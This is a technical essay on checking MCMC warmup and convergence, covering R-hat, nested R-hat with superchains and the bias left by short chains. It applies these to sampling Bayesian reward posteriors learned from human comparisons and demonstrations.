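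Starting every chain at 2 has the opposite effect. By symmetry, the average is unbiased at every T, and its standard error accurately measures its random error. But at T = 0.25 the draws have only 63% of the correct standard deviation, and their 95% interval contains only 78% of the posterior probability. Even a very precise check of the posterior mean would not detect this. Starting every chain at 3 produces both failures.

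The average can be precise but wrong only if the chains start off-centre, warmup is too short to correct this, and there are enough chains to make the standard error small compared with the remaining bias. This can happen whether the starting points are widely or narrowly spread. The sampled posterior can be too narrow only if the starting points are less spread out than the true posterior and warmup is too short. Adding chains doesn't change this, because four chains and 2,048 chains draw from the same narrow distribution, though 2,048 give a more precise estimate of its width.

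*How Should Parallel Langevin Chains Share Noise?* (Farell, 2026) shows that an estimate can become much more precise without a matching gain in accuracy. Farell ran eight chains at a time on logistic regression posteriors, the same family as the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted-sum reward, and arranged the random noise to cancel across the chains at every step. This left each chain's individual behavior unchanged but made their average fluctuate far less. On one data set, the variance of the estimated posterior mean fell by a factor of about 1,900, but its squared error, measured against a long reference run, fell only about fourfold.

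The remaining error came from the reference run and the sampler's own bias. Some of that bias would remain after any warmup, because this sampler omits the accept-or-reject test. The extra precision didn't extend to estimates of posterior variances and interval widths, whose own variance rose by as much as 45% in some settings.

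## Can diagnostics tell whether short chains have warmed up?

Nobody can compute the bias of an estimate directly, because that requires the posterior mean the chains are meant to find. Users rely instead on convergence diagnostics, most of which compare chains with one another. If chains that started in different places still give different estimates, the warmup may have been too short, but short chains also give different estimates after an adequate warmup.

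### R-hat by hand

R-hat, the most widely used of these diagnostics, goes back to Gelman and Rubin's work on multiple runs. It compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Suppose two chains each keep four draws of the weight on keeping the cup upright. The first has 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2, and the second has 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.

The within-chain variance, W, is the average of the chains' sample variances. Both are 2/3 here, so W = 0.667. The between-chain variance, B, is the sample variance of the two averages, which is 0.5. Then

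R-hat = √(1 + B/W) = √(1 + 0.5/0.667) = 1.32.

If the two averages were equal, R-hat would be exactly 1. (Some versions replace the 1 under the root with (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of draws per chain, so they can give values slightly below 1.)

Gelman and Rubin accepted R-hat values up to about 1.1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1.01 in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2021), because R-hat can dip below 1.1 well before the chains have converged. This can happen when the early iterations pull every chain towards the centre of the posterior, where the chains agree for a while before spreading out again. Vehtari and colleagues also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that a steady drift shows up as disagreement between them.

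For the two chains above, an R-hat of 1.01 would require averages within 0.16 of each other. If each chain had produced four independent draws from a posterior with variance 2/3, their averages would typically differ by about 0.58. The chains would therefore usually fail the test even with no warmup problem.

### Two reasons why chains disagree

Margossian and colleagues separate the two causes of disagreement. Imagine running a great many chains from one starting point, each with its own random numbers, and averaging their results. If the warmup was long enough, this average is the same for every starting point. If not, it varies from one starting point to the next, and the size of that variation is the nonstationary variance. The individual chains also scatter around the average for their starting point, and this scatter is the persistent variance. The variance of a chain's result is the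 sum of the two:

B = nonstationary variance + persistent variance.

In the example from the previous section, the posterior for the uprightness weight has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the chains start from a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Each chain keeps one draw. After a warmup of T = 1, the nonstationary variance is 4 exp(−2) = 0.54 and the persistent variance is 0.25 × (1 − exp(−2)) = 0.22. By T = 3, the nonstationary variance has fallen to 0.01, while the persistent variance has risen to 0.25, the variance of the posterior. More warmup can't reduce the persistent variance, but keeping more draws from each chain can.

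A variance can be informative about bias only if the two shrink together. They do in this example, where the squared bias is also 4 exp(−2T). The two are exactly equal only because of the numbers in this example, but Margossian and colleagues prove that the squared bias and the nonstationary variance (measured relative to the persistent variance) decay at the same exponential rate for the Langevin diffusion with a Gaussian posterior and a Gaussian start. They call the nonstationary variance a "proxy clock" for the bias.

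R-hat mixes the two variances. Margossian and colleagues show that even after an infinitely long warmup, the quantity that R-hat estimates is at least √(1 + 1/ESS), where ESS is the effective sample size of a single chain. This lower bound is 1.41 if each chain contributes one effective draw. Reducing it to 1.01 takes about 50 effective draws per chain, and adding chains doesn't lower it.

Margossian and Gelman saw this effect in their influenza model. With 1,000 sampling iterations per chain, R-hat was 1.00 in all five runs. With 10 per chain and the same warmup length, it was 1.22, 1.08, 0.95, 1.06 and 0.98, so three of the five runs failed the test. Experiments with longer warmups had already shown that 1,000 warmup iterations were enough, so lengthening the warmup, the usual response to such failures, would not help.

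For long chains the mixture is useful. Vats and Knudson, in *Revisiting the Gelman–Rubin Diagnostic* (2021), established a one-to-one relationship between R-hat and effective sample size. Bob Carpenter (2026), in *The high cost of split R-hat*, uses it to choose a threshold low enough to guarantee the precision he wants. Four chains with a combined effective sample size of 400 give an R-hat of about 1.005, or 1.01 if he splits each chain in half. The old threshold of 1.1 would accept four chains with a combined effective sample size of only 20. With one draw per chain, though, R-hat isn't defined, because there is no variation within a chain.

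### Nested R-hat

Margossian and colleagues' solution is to compare groups of chains. They start all M chains in a group at the same point and then run them independently, and they call the group a superchain. There are K superchains, each with its own starting point. With one draw per chain, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the M draws in each superchain, and take the variance of the K averages. This is the between-superchain variance, B.
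2. Take the variance of the M draws inside each superchain, and average it over the K superchains. This is the within-superchain variance, W.
3. Nested R-hat is √(1 + B/W).

(If the chains keep several draws each, step 1 averages all of them, and W is the variance between the chains' averages plus the average variance within a chain.)

Averaging M chains divides the persistent variance by M, because the chains' random numbers are independent. It leaves the nonstationary variance alone, because all M chains share a starting point. W, meanwhile, estimates the persistent variance of a single draw, since the chains inside a superchain differ only in their random numbers. So with many superchains,

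B/W = 1/M + nonstationary variance / persistent variance.

This holds for any sampler and any length of warmup. The user knows M, so they can allow for the first term exactly and accept the chains if

nested R-hat ≤ √(1 + 1/M + τ),

where τ is the largest acceptable ratio of nonstationary to persistent variance. Margossian and colleagues choose τ with the target precision in mind. An effective sample size of 2,000 means a squared random error of 0.0005 in units of the posterior variance, and they set τ to a fifth of that, 0.0001. With M = 128, the threshold is then about 1.004.

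The next table applies this to the uprightness weight, with 16 superchains of 128 chains each and starting points from the prior. The standard error is that of 2,048 independent posterior draws. The last column is the chance of passing the test, which is uncertain because 16 averages give only a rough estimate of B. (These figures, and those for this weight below, are the author's own calculations.)

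| Warmup T | Bias, in posterior standard deviations | Bias, in standard errors | Nested R-hat with unlimited superchains | Chance of passing with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 67 | 1.874 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 9 | 1.024 | below 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 3.3 | 1.007 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 1.004 | 47% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.004 | 55% |

With unlimited superchains, nested R-hat would cross the threshold at T = 6, when the bias is less than half a standard error. With the conventional threshold of 1.01, the user could stop at about T = 3.6, when the bias is five standard errors. Adding chains requires a stricter threshold for the same reason that it requires a longer warmup.

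With 16 superchains, the test reliably detects a bias of nine standard errors but not a bias of three. Once the chains have converged, the random error in B/W is about 0.003, which is 30 times the tolerance of 0.0001, and even perfectly warmed chains would fail 44% of the time. A single pass is therefore good evidence against a large bias but weak evidence that the tolerance has been met. Margossian and colleagues suggest averaging the diagnostic over several sampling iterations, which should reduce the noise, though by less than if successive draws were independent.

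### Tests on 2,048 chains

Margossian and colleagues tried this arrangement, with 16 superchains of 128 chains each, on five posteriors with a single mode and one with two modes, which the test flagged. The single-mode posteriors included the Rosenbrock distribution and a logistic regression with 25 parameters, fitted to credit records. The Bradley–Terry model is also a logistic regression. Two more came from hierarchical models, one of a coaching programme in eight schools and one of how patients absorb a drug.

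The largest, with 501 parameters, was an item-response model of 400 students answering 100 questions. Such a model is also close to Bradley–Terry, with the student and the question in place of the two competitors, because the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the student's ability minus the question's difficulty.

They stopped the warmup at various points between 10 and 1,000 iterations, kept one draw per chain, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used very long runs to get near-exact posterior means, then compared nested R-hat with the squared error of each estimate. Estimates with a larger nested R-hat tended to have larger squared errors. If only random error remains after warmup, 5% of squared errors should exceed a level calculated in advance. Among estimates that passed the nested R-hat threshold, the share exceeding that level approached 5% for all five models,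 though it was sometimes higher.

Nested R-hat had no useful correlation with the error unless the chains in each group shared a starting point. With independent starts, the averaging that removes the persistent variance also shrinks the nonstationary variance, so the evidence of an incomplete warmup disappears.

For the item-response model, the squared error fell faster with independent starts than with fewer distinct starting points, but for the two hierarchical models it fell more slowly. Each extra starting point is another chance for a chain to begin in a difficult region, and the sampler shortens its steps for all chains when one gets stuck.

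They recommend between 8 and 256 starting points for 2,048 chains. With only two superchains, the averages can agree by chance. In the uprightness example at T = 3, two superchains of 1,024 chains would pass 13% of the time despite a bias of nine standard errors. With 1,024 superchains of two chains each, the persistent variance adds 1/2 to B/W, compared with 1/128 for superchains of 128 chains. Random variation in this larger term hides any remaining nonstationary variance.

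These tests are encouraging for reward posteriors from comparisons because two of the models closely resemble them. But the tests checked only posterior means. A risk bound depends on a tail of the posterior, so a user who wants such a bound should compute nested R-hat for the tail event, for instance by recording 1 when a draw of the weight is negative and 0 otherwise.

Vehtari and colleagues show that whether R-hat detects a problem can depend on the quantity it is computed on. They simulated four chains with the same mean but gave one a third of the variance of the others. Traditional R-hat missed the difference, staying well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version detected it because it is also computed on each draw's distance from the middle of the distribution.

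### How far apart must the starting points be?

Nested R-hat measures the nonstationary variance, but the user cares about the bias. Margossian and colleagues call the diagnostic reliable if passing the test guarantees that the squared bias is below some limit, ε, in units of the posterior variance. For the Langevin diffusion, with starting mean μ₀ and variance s₀² and posterior mean μ and variance s², they prove that this is so if and only if

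s₀² > τ × [(μ₀ − μ)²/ε − s²],

unless the initial bias was within the limit to begin with. When τ and ε are equal and small, the condition says roughly that the standard deviation of the starting points must be at least their mean's distance from the posterior mean. As before, this is because warmup shrinks the influence of both by the same factor.

The prior in the uprightness example only just meets this condition, because its standard deviation is 2 and its mean is 2 away from the posterior mean. The earlier start, with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, fails it badly because its mean is 8 away. With that start and unlimited superchains, the chains pass the test at about T = 5.3, when the bias is still 3.6 standard errors.

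If every chain starts at 3, the nonstationary variance is zero throughout, and the chains pass as often as perfectly warmed ones would, even though the bias at T = 0.25 is 70 standard errors. A user who starts all the chains at the best-fit reward is in this situation.

Priors are usually safe starting distributions, since their means are seldom more than two prior standard deviations from the posterior mean. At that distance, a pass (again with unlimited superchains) would limit the bias to about 0.02 posterior standard deviations, or 0.9 standard errors for 2,048 chains. A very wide start can delay a pass, since the nonstationary variance can remain large long after the bias has gone. Chains can also start from a quick approximation to the posterior. Margossian and colleagues' theorem implies that switching from the prior to this approximation preserves reliability if it reduces the squared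 bias by more than it reduces the variance of the starts.

Suitable starting points can also come from fitting the model to random subsets of the data. *Combining longitudinal cohort studies to examine cardiovascular risk factor trajectories* (2025) used eight random tenths of its data to start eight superchains of 16 chains, with only 60 warmup iterations and 40 sampling iterations each. In a large data set, estimates from a tenth of the data should scatter about three times as widely as the posterior and centre close to its mean, as the theorem requires. This method would work less well for a robot that has asked its user 20 questions, because a tenth of the data would be two answers.

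### How chains can agree and still be wrong

Chains can agree on a wrong answer because they share a starting point or because they all miss the same part of the posterior. In the second case, more careful arithmetic doesn't help. The statistician Austin Brown (2026), who is not the Brown of the risk bounds, proves this in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* for samplers that draw every proposal from one fixed distribution, regardless of the chain's current position. One example is the sampler for language-model preferences from Oh and colleagues, which proposes weights uniformly at random.

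Suppose 30% of the posterior probability lies in a region that the fixed distribution proposes only once in ten million draws. If 2,048 chains start from that same distribution and run for 100 iterations each, the chance that even one proposal lands in the region is about 2%.

Suppose a second set of chains uses the same proposals and random numbers, but its target has almost no probability in that region and is proportional to the posterior elsewhere. The two sets are identical until a proposal lands in the region. If the second set has converged to its target, R-hat will be close to 1 for both sets, even though the first is missing 30% of the posterior. Brown's proof uses this comparison and applies to any diagnostic that uses only the chains' output.

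Brown instead proposes calculating the required run length in advance. For these samplers, it grows exponentially with the relative entropy, which measures how far the proposal distribution is from the posterior. If the two are normal distributions whose means differ by one standard deviation in each of 20 dimensions, a chain needs about exp(10), or 22,000, iterations. For Bayesian logistic regression with a normal approximation as the proposal, one can estimate the run length from the data. This is useful for Bradley–Terry posteriors, but the theory covers only this family of samplers.

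Samplers that move locally have a similar problem if they rarely cross between parts of the posterior. The textbook *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) points out that chains confined to one part look just like converged chains, and that telling them apart requires some knowledge of the posterior.

A longer list of diagnostics can still miss bias. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (2026) analyses a checklist of m tests, each of which compares the average of some quantity with its value under the posterior. Even if the user picks the best possible m tests and the chains pass them all exactly, some other quantity can still be biased. The paper calculates how large this bias can be in the worst case, which may not be typical. The result suggests testing quantities that the robot will use, such as the difference in reward between two movements.

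### What the standard error leaves out

Effective sample size and the Monte Carlo standard error give no warning of any of these failures. To see why, take a set of draws and add 0.8 to every one. The estimate of the posterior mean is now off by a further 0.8. But the variance of the draws is unchanged, and so are the autocorrelations (the correlations between draws a given number of steps apart). The usual formula for effective sample size,

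ESS = N / (1 + 2 × the sum of the autocorrelations),

where N is the total number of draws, therefore gives the same answer as before. So does the standard error, which depends only on the effective sample size and the spread of the draws. R-hat doesn't change either, for that matter. It can warn of bias only when different starting points lead to different biases.

The survey *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) describes a better way to estimate autocorrelations from many short chains, by measuring each draw against the average of all the chains instead of its own chain's average. This improves the estimate of the random error, but the estimate still doesn't include the bias.

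Superchains can also lead a user to underestimate the random error. The chains in a superchain share a starting point, and while they still depend on it, their draws are correlated, so 2,048 draws give less information than 2,048 independent ones. In the uprightness example at T = 3, dividing the standard deviation of the draws by √2,048 gives a standard error of 0.011, but the true random error is 0.027 because there are only 16 starting points. Calculating the standard error from the 16 superchain averages avoids this mistake. Even then, the bias of 0.10 is nearly four times the corrected standard error.

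For this reason, Margossian and Gelman advise checking for convergence first and only then looking at the standard error. They observe that checking often takes more computation than the estimate itself. Their 40 draws were accurate enough for the medical question, but they knew this only because they had 4,000 draws to compare them with.

### Deciding when to stop

Most users fix the warmup length in advance, and a pilot run is one way to choose it. *GPU-accelerated Bayesian inference for block-cave geometry recovery via muon tomography* (2026), which reconstructs the shape of an underground mine, ran 256 chains from random starting points, inspected their paths and autocorrelations, and then settled on 8,192 iterations after tuning. The chains were therefore not especially short, even though the analysis used the "many short chains" approach.

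*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, finds no universally reliable rule for deciding when to stop MCMC sampling. It describes a psychometric simulation study that compared four rules. Estimates of the properties of test questions tended to be more accurate under rules based on the precision of a single chain than under rules that compare chains, but the choice of rule made little difference to estimates for individual people. This is only indirect evidence about warmup, because how accurately a study recovers the values that generated the data depends on how informative the data are as well as on the sampler.

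Running many chains makes one kind of rule more practical, because the average over 2,048 chains at a single iteration is already precise enough for the user to see whether it is still moving. *Faster parallel MCMC* (2026) monitors such averages over a moving window. When the fluctuations become small, it treats the chains as nearly converged and switches to a more exact sampler. *Stop the Sampler! Classifier-Based Adaptive Stopping for Sampling Kernels* (2026) describes an older diagnostic, Geweke's, which similarly compares the average over an early stretch of a chain with the average over a late stretch.

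Watching for movement can catch a failure that nested R-hat misses. If every chain starts at 3, the superchains agree from the beginning, but their common average falls from 3 to 2.78 by T = 0.25 and is still falling. However, this check can miss slow movement. If the bias shrinks by only 0.1% per iteration, a bias of one posterior standard deviation changes by 0.01 standard deviations over ten iterations. An average of 2,048 independent draws would typically miss the posterior mean by 0.022, so a rule that tolerates fluctuations of that size would stop too early. It makes sense to use both checks because they fail in different circumstances.

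Margossian's 2026 lecture notes raise the possibility of computing nested R-hat at every iteration and stopping automatically when it is low enough. But they describe the relation between nonstationary variance and squared bias, beyond cases like the Gaussian one, as "ongoing research". Noise could also make such a rule stop too early. In the uprightness example, a single check at T = 4 has a 12% chance of passing by luck, and checking at every iteration and stopping at the first pass gives many more opportunities for a lucky pass. Requiring a low average over a window of iterations would make an early stop less likely, but the run would be somewhat longer.

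## Which reward posteriors are easy to sample, and which are not?

How long a chain needs to warm up depends on the shape of the posterior. That shape depends on modelling choices, such as how to fix the scale of the weights and whether to learn from comparisons or demonstrations. People often make these choices for reasons unrelated to sampling.

### One peak, and a warmup that one can calculate

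The easiest case combines a weighted-sum reward, Bradley–Terry comparisons and an independent normal prior on each weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Write xᵢ for the features of the option the person chose in comparison i minus those of the option they rejected. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

ℓ(w) = Σᵢ log σ(w·xᵢ / τ) − |w|² / (2s²).

The Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives, describes how this function bends. The second derivative of log σ(z) is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so

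H(w) = −(1/τ²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ − I/s²,

where pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ / τ) is the modelled probability of the person's actual answer and I is the identity matrix. Along any direction u of length one, the curvature is

uᵀH(w)u = −(1/τ²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(u·xᵢ)² − 1/s².

No term is positive and the last one is strictly negative, so the log posterior bends downwards along every straight line, which makes the posterior log-concave. It can't have two peaks, because the log posterior would have to dip between them and so bend upwards somewhere. It has one peak because the prior term falls without limit far from the origin. Without the prior there might be none. For instance, both answers in the coffee example fit any weights with w₁ = w₂ > 0, and the fit keeps improving as the weights grow.

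The curvature also determines how fast a chain warms up. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the curvature in any direction lies between m = 1/s² and L = 1/s² + Λ/(4τ²) in size. Here Λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which is large when many questions tested the same thing. The ratio of the two is an upper bound on the condition number,

κ ≤ L/m = 1 + s²Λ / (4τ²).

For the two coffee answers Λ is 9, so κ is at most 3.25.

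Comparing two copies of the Langevin diffusion shows why κ matters. Both copies have the gradient of ℓ as the drift and the same random noise, but they start from different points. The noise cancels from the difference between them, and because ℓ curves downwards by at least m everywhere, the distance between them shrinks at least as fast as exp(−mt). If one copy starts from a draw from the posterior, its distribution remains the posterior, so the other copy's distribution must approach the posterior at that rate from any starting point. A computer has to take finite steps, and steps much longer than 1/L overshoot in the direction where ℓ curves most sharply. With steps of 1/L, each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − 1/κ.

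Suppose a person answers 20 questions whose feature differences have length one, with s = τ = 1. Even if every question tested the same feature, κ would be at most 6, and 26 steps would shrink the bias to a hundredth. If τ is 0.1, the bound on κ rises to 501 and the number of steps to about 2,300. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a number of small steps roughly proportional to √κ, which is about 22 here, because its ball rolls across the posterior instead of wandering. (These are worst cases. An answer that the model gives a probability of 0.99 adds only 4% of the maximum curvature.)

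Restricting the weights to a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, preserves log-concavity. Merker and colleagues restrict the weights this way by limiting the length of the weight vector to at most one. Shen and colleagues do so by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, but learning τ at the same time removes the guarantee of log-concavity, because the log-likelihood then contains products of unknowns.

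### The same model on a circle

Brown and colleagues instead fix the scale by rescaling every proposed weight vector to length one, with τ = 1, so that they can compare policies under rewards of the same size. The permitted weights then form the surface of a sphere, which isn't convex.

With two features the surface is a circle. Suppose the robot has asked 20 pairs of questions about feature one, with options that differ by one unit, and in each pair the person gave one answer each way. It has asked nothing about feature two. The likelihood is

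L(w) = [σ(w₁) σ(−w₁)]²⁰,

which is highest at w₁ = 0. On the circle that leaves two points, (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| Weights on features one and two | Density relative to the peaks |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 0.008 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.09 |
| (0, −1) | 1 |

The other half of the circle is a mirror image, so both routes between the peaks cross a point with a density of 0.008. Each contradictory pair contributes a factor of σ(1)σ(−1) = 0.197 at that point instead of 0.25, and the difference compounds over 20 pairs. With 40 pairs, the density there would be 0.00007.

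With the normal prior, the same answers give a posterior that is easy to sample. It has one peak at (0, 0), with standard deviations of 0.30 for feature one and 1 for feature two, which suggests that the person doesn't care about feature one and might not care about feature two either. The circle rules this out because it requires the person's preferences to have a total strength of one. If the person doesn't care about feature one, they must either strongly like or strongly dislike feature two.

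A few more questions would largely fix this. Each answer in favour of feature two multiplies the ratio between the peaks by e (about 2.7), so after three such answers the wrong peak is only a twentieth as high as the right one, though it remains a local peak until the 14th. The gap also depends on only one feature being left to explain the person's choices. If there were a third feature that no question had involved, the points with w₁ = 0 would form a connected ring, and a chain could move around it. Brown and colleagues use 64 features, so such a gap seems unlikely in their work unless the answers had forced nearly all the weights to zero.

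### Directions that the data leave open

In that example, changing the weight on feature two doesn't change the likelihood, so feature two is an unidentified direction. Such directions are common in reward learning, and some remain no matter how much data the robot collects.

Adding the same constant to every option's reward changes no comparison. Brown and colleagues write that affine transformations of the reward leave their likelihood unchanged. This is true of adding a constant to every recording's total, but doubling the totals does change the likelihood because they fix τ.

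Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is less obvious. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. When the discounted rewards along a recording of T moves are summed, the added terms cancel except for γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). Shaping therefore doesn't change the comparison between two recordings of equal length that share a start and an end.

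With demonstrations, shaping lowers the optimal action value Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action a. The choice probabilities don't change, because they depend only on differences between actions in the same situation. In a grid of 100 squares with four actions in each, a reward for every square and action has 400 components, and demonstrations fail to determine it along at least 100 independent directions. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, citing Skalse and colleagues among others, that several reward functions can explain behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations.

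In directions that the comparisons don't inform, the prior alone determines the posterior's spread. These directions are usually the widest, so a chain takes longest to explore them. Suppose a person makes 100 comparisons between options that differ by one unit in feature one and not at all in feature two, and is nearly undecided each time. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the curvature of the negative log posterior is 26 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and the posterior standard deviations are 0.20 and 1.

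If every chain starts at the best-fit point and runs for t = 0.2, or about five steps of length 1/L, the draws of the first weight have almost exactly the right spread. The draws of the second weight have only 57% of the right spread, and their 95% interval contains 74% of the posterior probability. The robot is therefore most overconfident about the feature on which it has no evidence. The second weight takes about 30 steps to reach 95% of the right spread, or about 2,900 if the prior has a standard deviation of 10. The matrix that rescales the dimensions in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would help, but the sampler has to estimate it from draws that already cover the wide direction.

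Chains that start from the prior don't have this problem. The second weight's posterior is the same as its prior, so its draws are right from the start, and the first weight's draws are very nearly right after the same five steps. This holds only if the prior treats the two weights as independent. If the prior links them, evidence about the first also shifts the posterior for the second, which then needs a warmup too.

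Brown and colleagues' results for the Atari game Beam Rider suggest why it matters to sample the posterior well. They tested a policy that presses no buttons and survives for 99,994 steps without scoring. Its mean reward under the posterior was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best of four partly trained players. But its 5th percentile was −1,557, while each player's was at least 7.9. The ranked demonstrations presumably provided little evidence about such a long, idle game, so its reward varied widely across the draws.

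If the distribution is roughly normal, draws with 57% of that spread would give a bound of about −850, which is still alarming. Doing nothing would look safer than the weakest player only if the spread fell below 6% of its correct size.

Fixing part of the model can have the same effect as starting every chain at one point. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) fit a normal approximation to the reward posterior alongside a single estimate of the action values, which removes most of the freedom to shift those values. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) compared this method with MCMC on a grid of nine squares. For some squares, the method's distributions were much narrower than MCMC's, and the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under them.

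### Why demonstrations can produce several peaks

The proof of a single peak fails for demonstrations because of planning. The log-likelihood of one demonstrated action is

αQ(s, a) − log Σ_b exp(αQ(s, b)).

For comparisons, the first term is a reward, which is linear in the weights, so subtracting a convex function (one that bends upwards) from it gives a function that bends downwards. For demonstrations, the first term is the optimal action value, which is the largest of many linear functions, one for each policy that the demonstrator could follow afterwards. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this value is convex in the reward. The log-likelihood is then one convex function minus another, which can bend either way.

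A small example shows how this creates peaks. Turning left leads to a kitchen and a workshop, and turning right leads to nothing of value. A robot sees a person turn left ten times but never sees which room they enter. Let k and h be the values of the kitchen and the workshop to the person. Turning left is worth the larger of the two, so with α = 1 the likelihood is σ(max(k, h))¹⁰. Under standard normal priors, the posterior has one peak at k = 1.63, h = 0 and another at k = 0, h = 1.63. Wanting either room is enough to explain the left turns, and the prior favours explanations in which the person wants only one.

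On the easiest path between the peaks, the density falls to 39% of its maximum, which a chain could cross without much difficulty. After 100 left turns it falls to 0.9%. Seeing which room the person enters would settle the matter much better than seeing more left turns. (These are the author's own calculations.)

Posteriors from demonstrations can nonetheless be easy to sample. Bajgar and colleagues' experiment used nine squares, including a goal worth 10 that ended the task and an obstacle worth −30. The posterior for the goal's reward included both positive and mildly negative values, since the demonstrator might have headed there because they liked it or because everywhere else was worse. The posterior for another square was strongly skewed. Even so, 1,000 draws after 100 warmup steps gave an R-hat of at most 1.01 for every square, and a second sampler that moved in a different way produced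 matching distributions. Nine squares is a small problem, but intermediate reward values also connect the two explanations for heading to the goal, whereas the kitchen and the workshop are separate.

Their sampler draws action values instead of rewards. The likelihood is log-concave in the action values because its first term is now linear. Computing the reward from the action values takes a single step. Some difficulty remains because the prior is over rewards, and translating it into action values reintroduces the maximum.

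Choi and Kim follow the posterior's gradient to a peak instead of sampling, though the peak may be only a local one. They argue that a peak is better than the posterior mean, and give an example, with five situations in a row, where the optimal policy for the mean reward contradicts the demonstrations. In their gridworld tests with 36 weights and the correct prior, policies from the posterior mean fell short of the expert's value by 2.21, and policies from the peak fell short by 0.16.

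That result is odd, because Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies that the mean should do at least as well on average if the prior and the choice model are both right. The choice model wasn't quite right, since the simulated expert made no mistakes, and with ten sets of demonstrations, the result could be due to chance. The chains may also have stopped too soon.

### A proof of rapid mixing, and its limits

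Ramachandran and Amir proved that their sampler converges quickly in one case, where the reward of each of N situations has a uniform prior between −R_max and R_max, and R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The distribution of its draws is then within a distance ε of the posterior after a number of steps of order N² log(1/ε).

The proof rests on an earlier result by Applegate and Kannan about functions that are nearly log-concave. Let b be the largest amount by which the log posterior falls short of being concave. The bound on the number of steps then contains the factor exp(2b). Ramachandran and Amir calculate

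b = 2αN R_max / (1 − γ),

which doesn't grow with N if R_max is proportional to 1/N. But it needn't be small. With α = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, b is 20 and the factor is exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The bound is polynomial in N and still useless for choosing a warmup.

The condition on R_max also changes the choice model, although Ramachandran and Amir write that it "is not really a restriction" because one can scale the rewards up afterwards without changing the best policy. With 100 situations and the same values of α and γ, no two action values can differ by more than 0.2, so a demonstrator with two options picks the better one at most 55% of the time. The theorem then covers people who choose almost at random, whose demonstrations barely move the posterior away from the flat prior. To describe a competent demonstrator, one would have to raise α in proportion to N, which makes b grow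 with N and the bound grow exponentially.

Ramachandran and Amir's proof omits the sum over actions that turns action values into probabilities, which also depends on the reward. This gap looks repairable, because the full log-likelihood also varies by only a bounded amount when rewards are this small. Chan and van der Schaar object that the bound doesn't apply when there are infinitely many situations and quickly becomes vacuous as a finite number of them grows. When Ramachandran and Amir discuss estimates elsewhere in the paper, they describe the posterior in such problems as typically multimodal, but their theorem covers a case in which extra peaks are too shallow to matter much.

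### A reward and its opposite

The posterior can also have several peaks when it is uncertain whether the person chooses well. Reversing the signs of both the inverse temperature β and the reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. For example, a person who wants the cup upright and chooses sensibly gives the same answers as one who wants the coffee spilled and reliably picks the wrong option. If the prior allows both signs of β and is symmetric between them, the posterior has two mirror-image peaks that stay equally high however many comparisons are collected. The symmetry also holds for demonstrations if the demonstrator with negative β plans to do as badly as possible later on.

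Chan and van der Schaar, like most people who use these models, rule out negative values of β from the start, which removes the second peak. That is sensible for one person who understood the question, but less clearly so for paid annotators, some of whom may have misread the instructions and reversed their answers. Suppose the modeller gives each of five annotators a 10% chance of having reversed their answers, and all five agree. The reward that matches their answers is then 9⁵, or about 59,000, times as probable as its opposite. The second peak still exists, and a chain that starts near it may stay there, but an accurate sample would have almost no draws from it.

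Whether a person's behaviour can ever reveal how rational they are is a broader question, and no sampler can answer it.

### Several people, and no names on the answers

In Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but already full, and the other two hold cooked meals and toys, so people reasonably disagree. The robot receives rankings of possible movements without knowing who gave which. Myers and colleagues model each ranking as coming from one of M people, where person m has reward weights w_m and supplies a share α_m of the answers. The probability of a ranking x is

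P(x) = Σₘ αₘ P(x | wₘ).

This sum does not depend on the order of the people. The prior is also the same for every person, so exchanging two people's weights and shares leaves the posterior unchanged. With M people, each distinct explanation of the data therefore appears M! times, which is twice for two people and 120 times for five. Statisticians call movement between these copies label switching.

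Every copy gives the same prediction of the next ranking, so a chain that visits only one predicts just as well. The copies do matter when estimating each person's weights, because the average of w₁ over the whole posterior equals the average of w₂, however much the two people disagree, and describes neither of them. Myers and colleagues pair each learned set of weights with the most similar true one before scoring their estimates.

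The number of peaks can also be a poor guide to how hard a posterior is to sample. One of their demonstrations has two people with equal shares and one weight each, and two options with feature values of 50 and −50. The data are one answer favoring each option. The likelihood is close to its maximum of 1/4 when one weight is clearly positive and the other clearly negative, and close to zero when both have the same sign, unless one of them is tiny.

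With the standard normal prior that they use elsewhere, the density has a single peak at (0, 0), where both people are indifferent. Only 1% of the probability lies within 0.15 of that point, but a chain that takes small steps must pass near it to switch the two people. The obstacle is this narrow neck between two broad regions, even though the density doesn't dip along the way.

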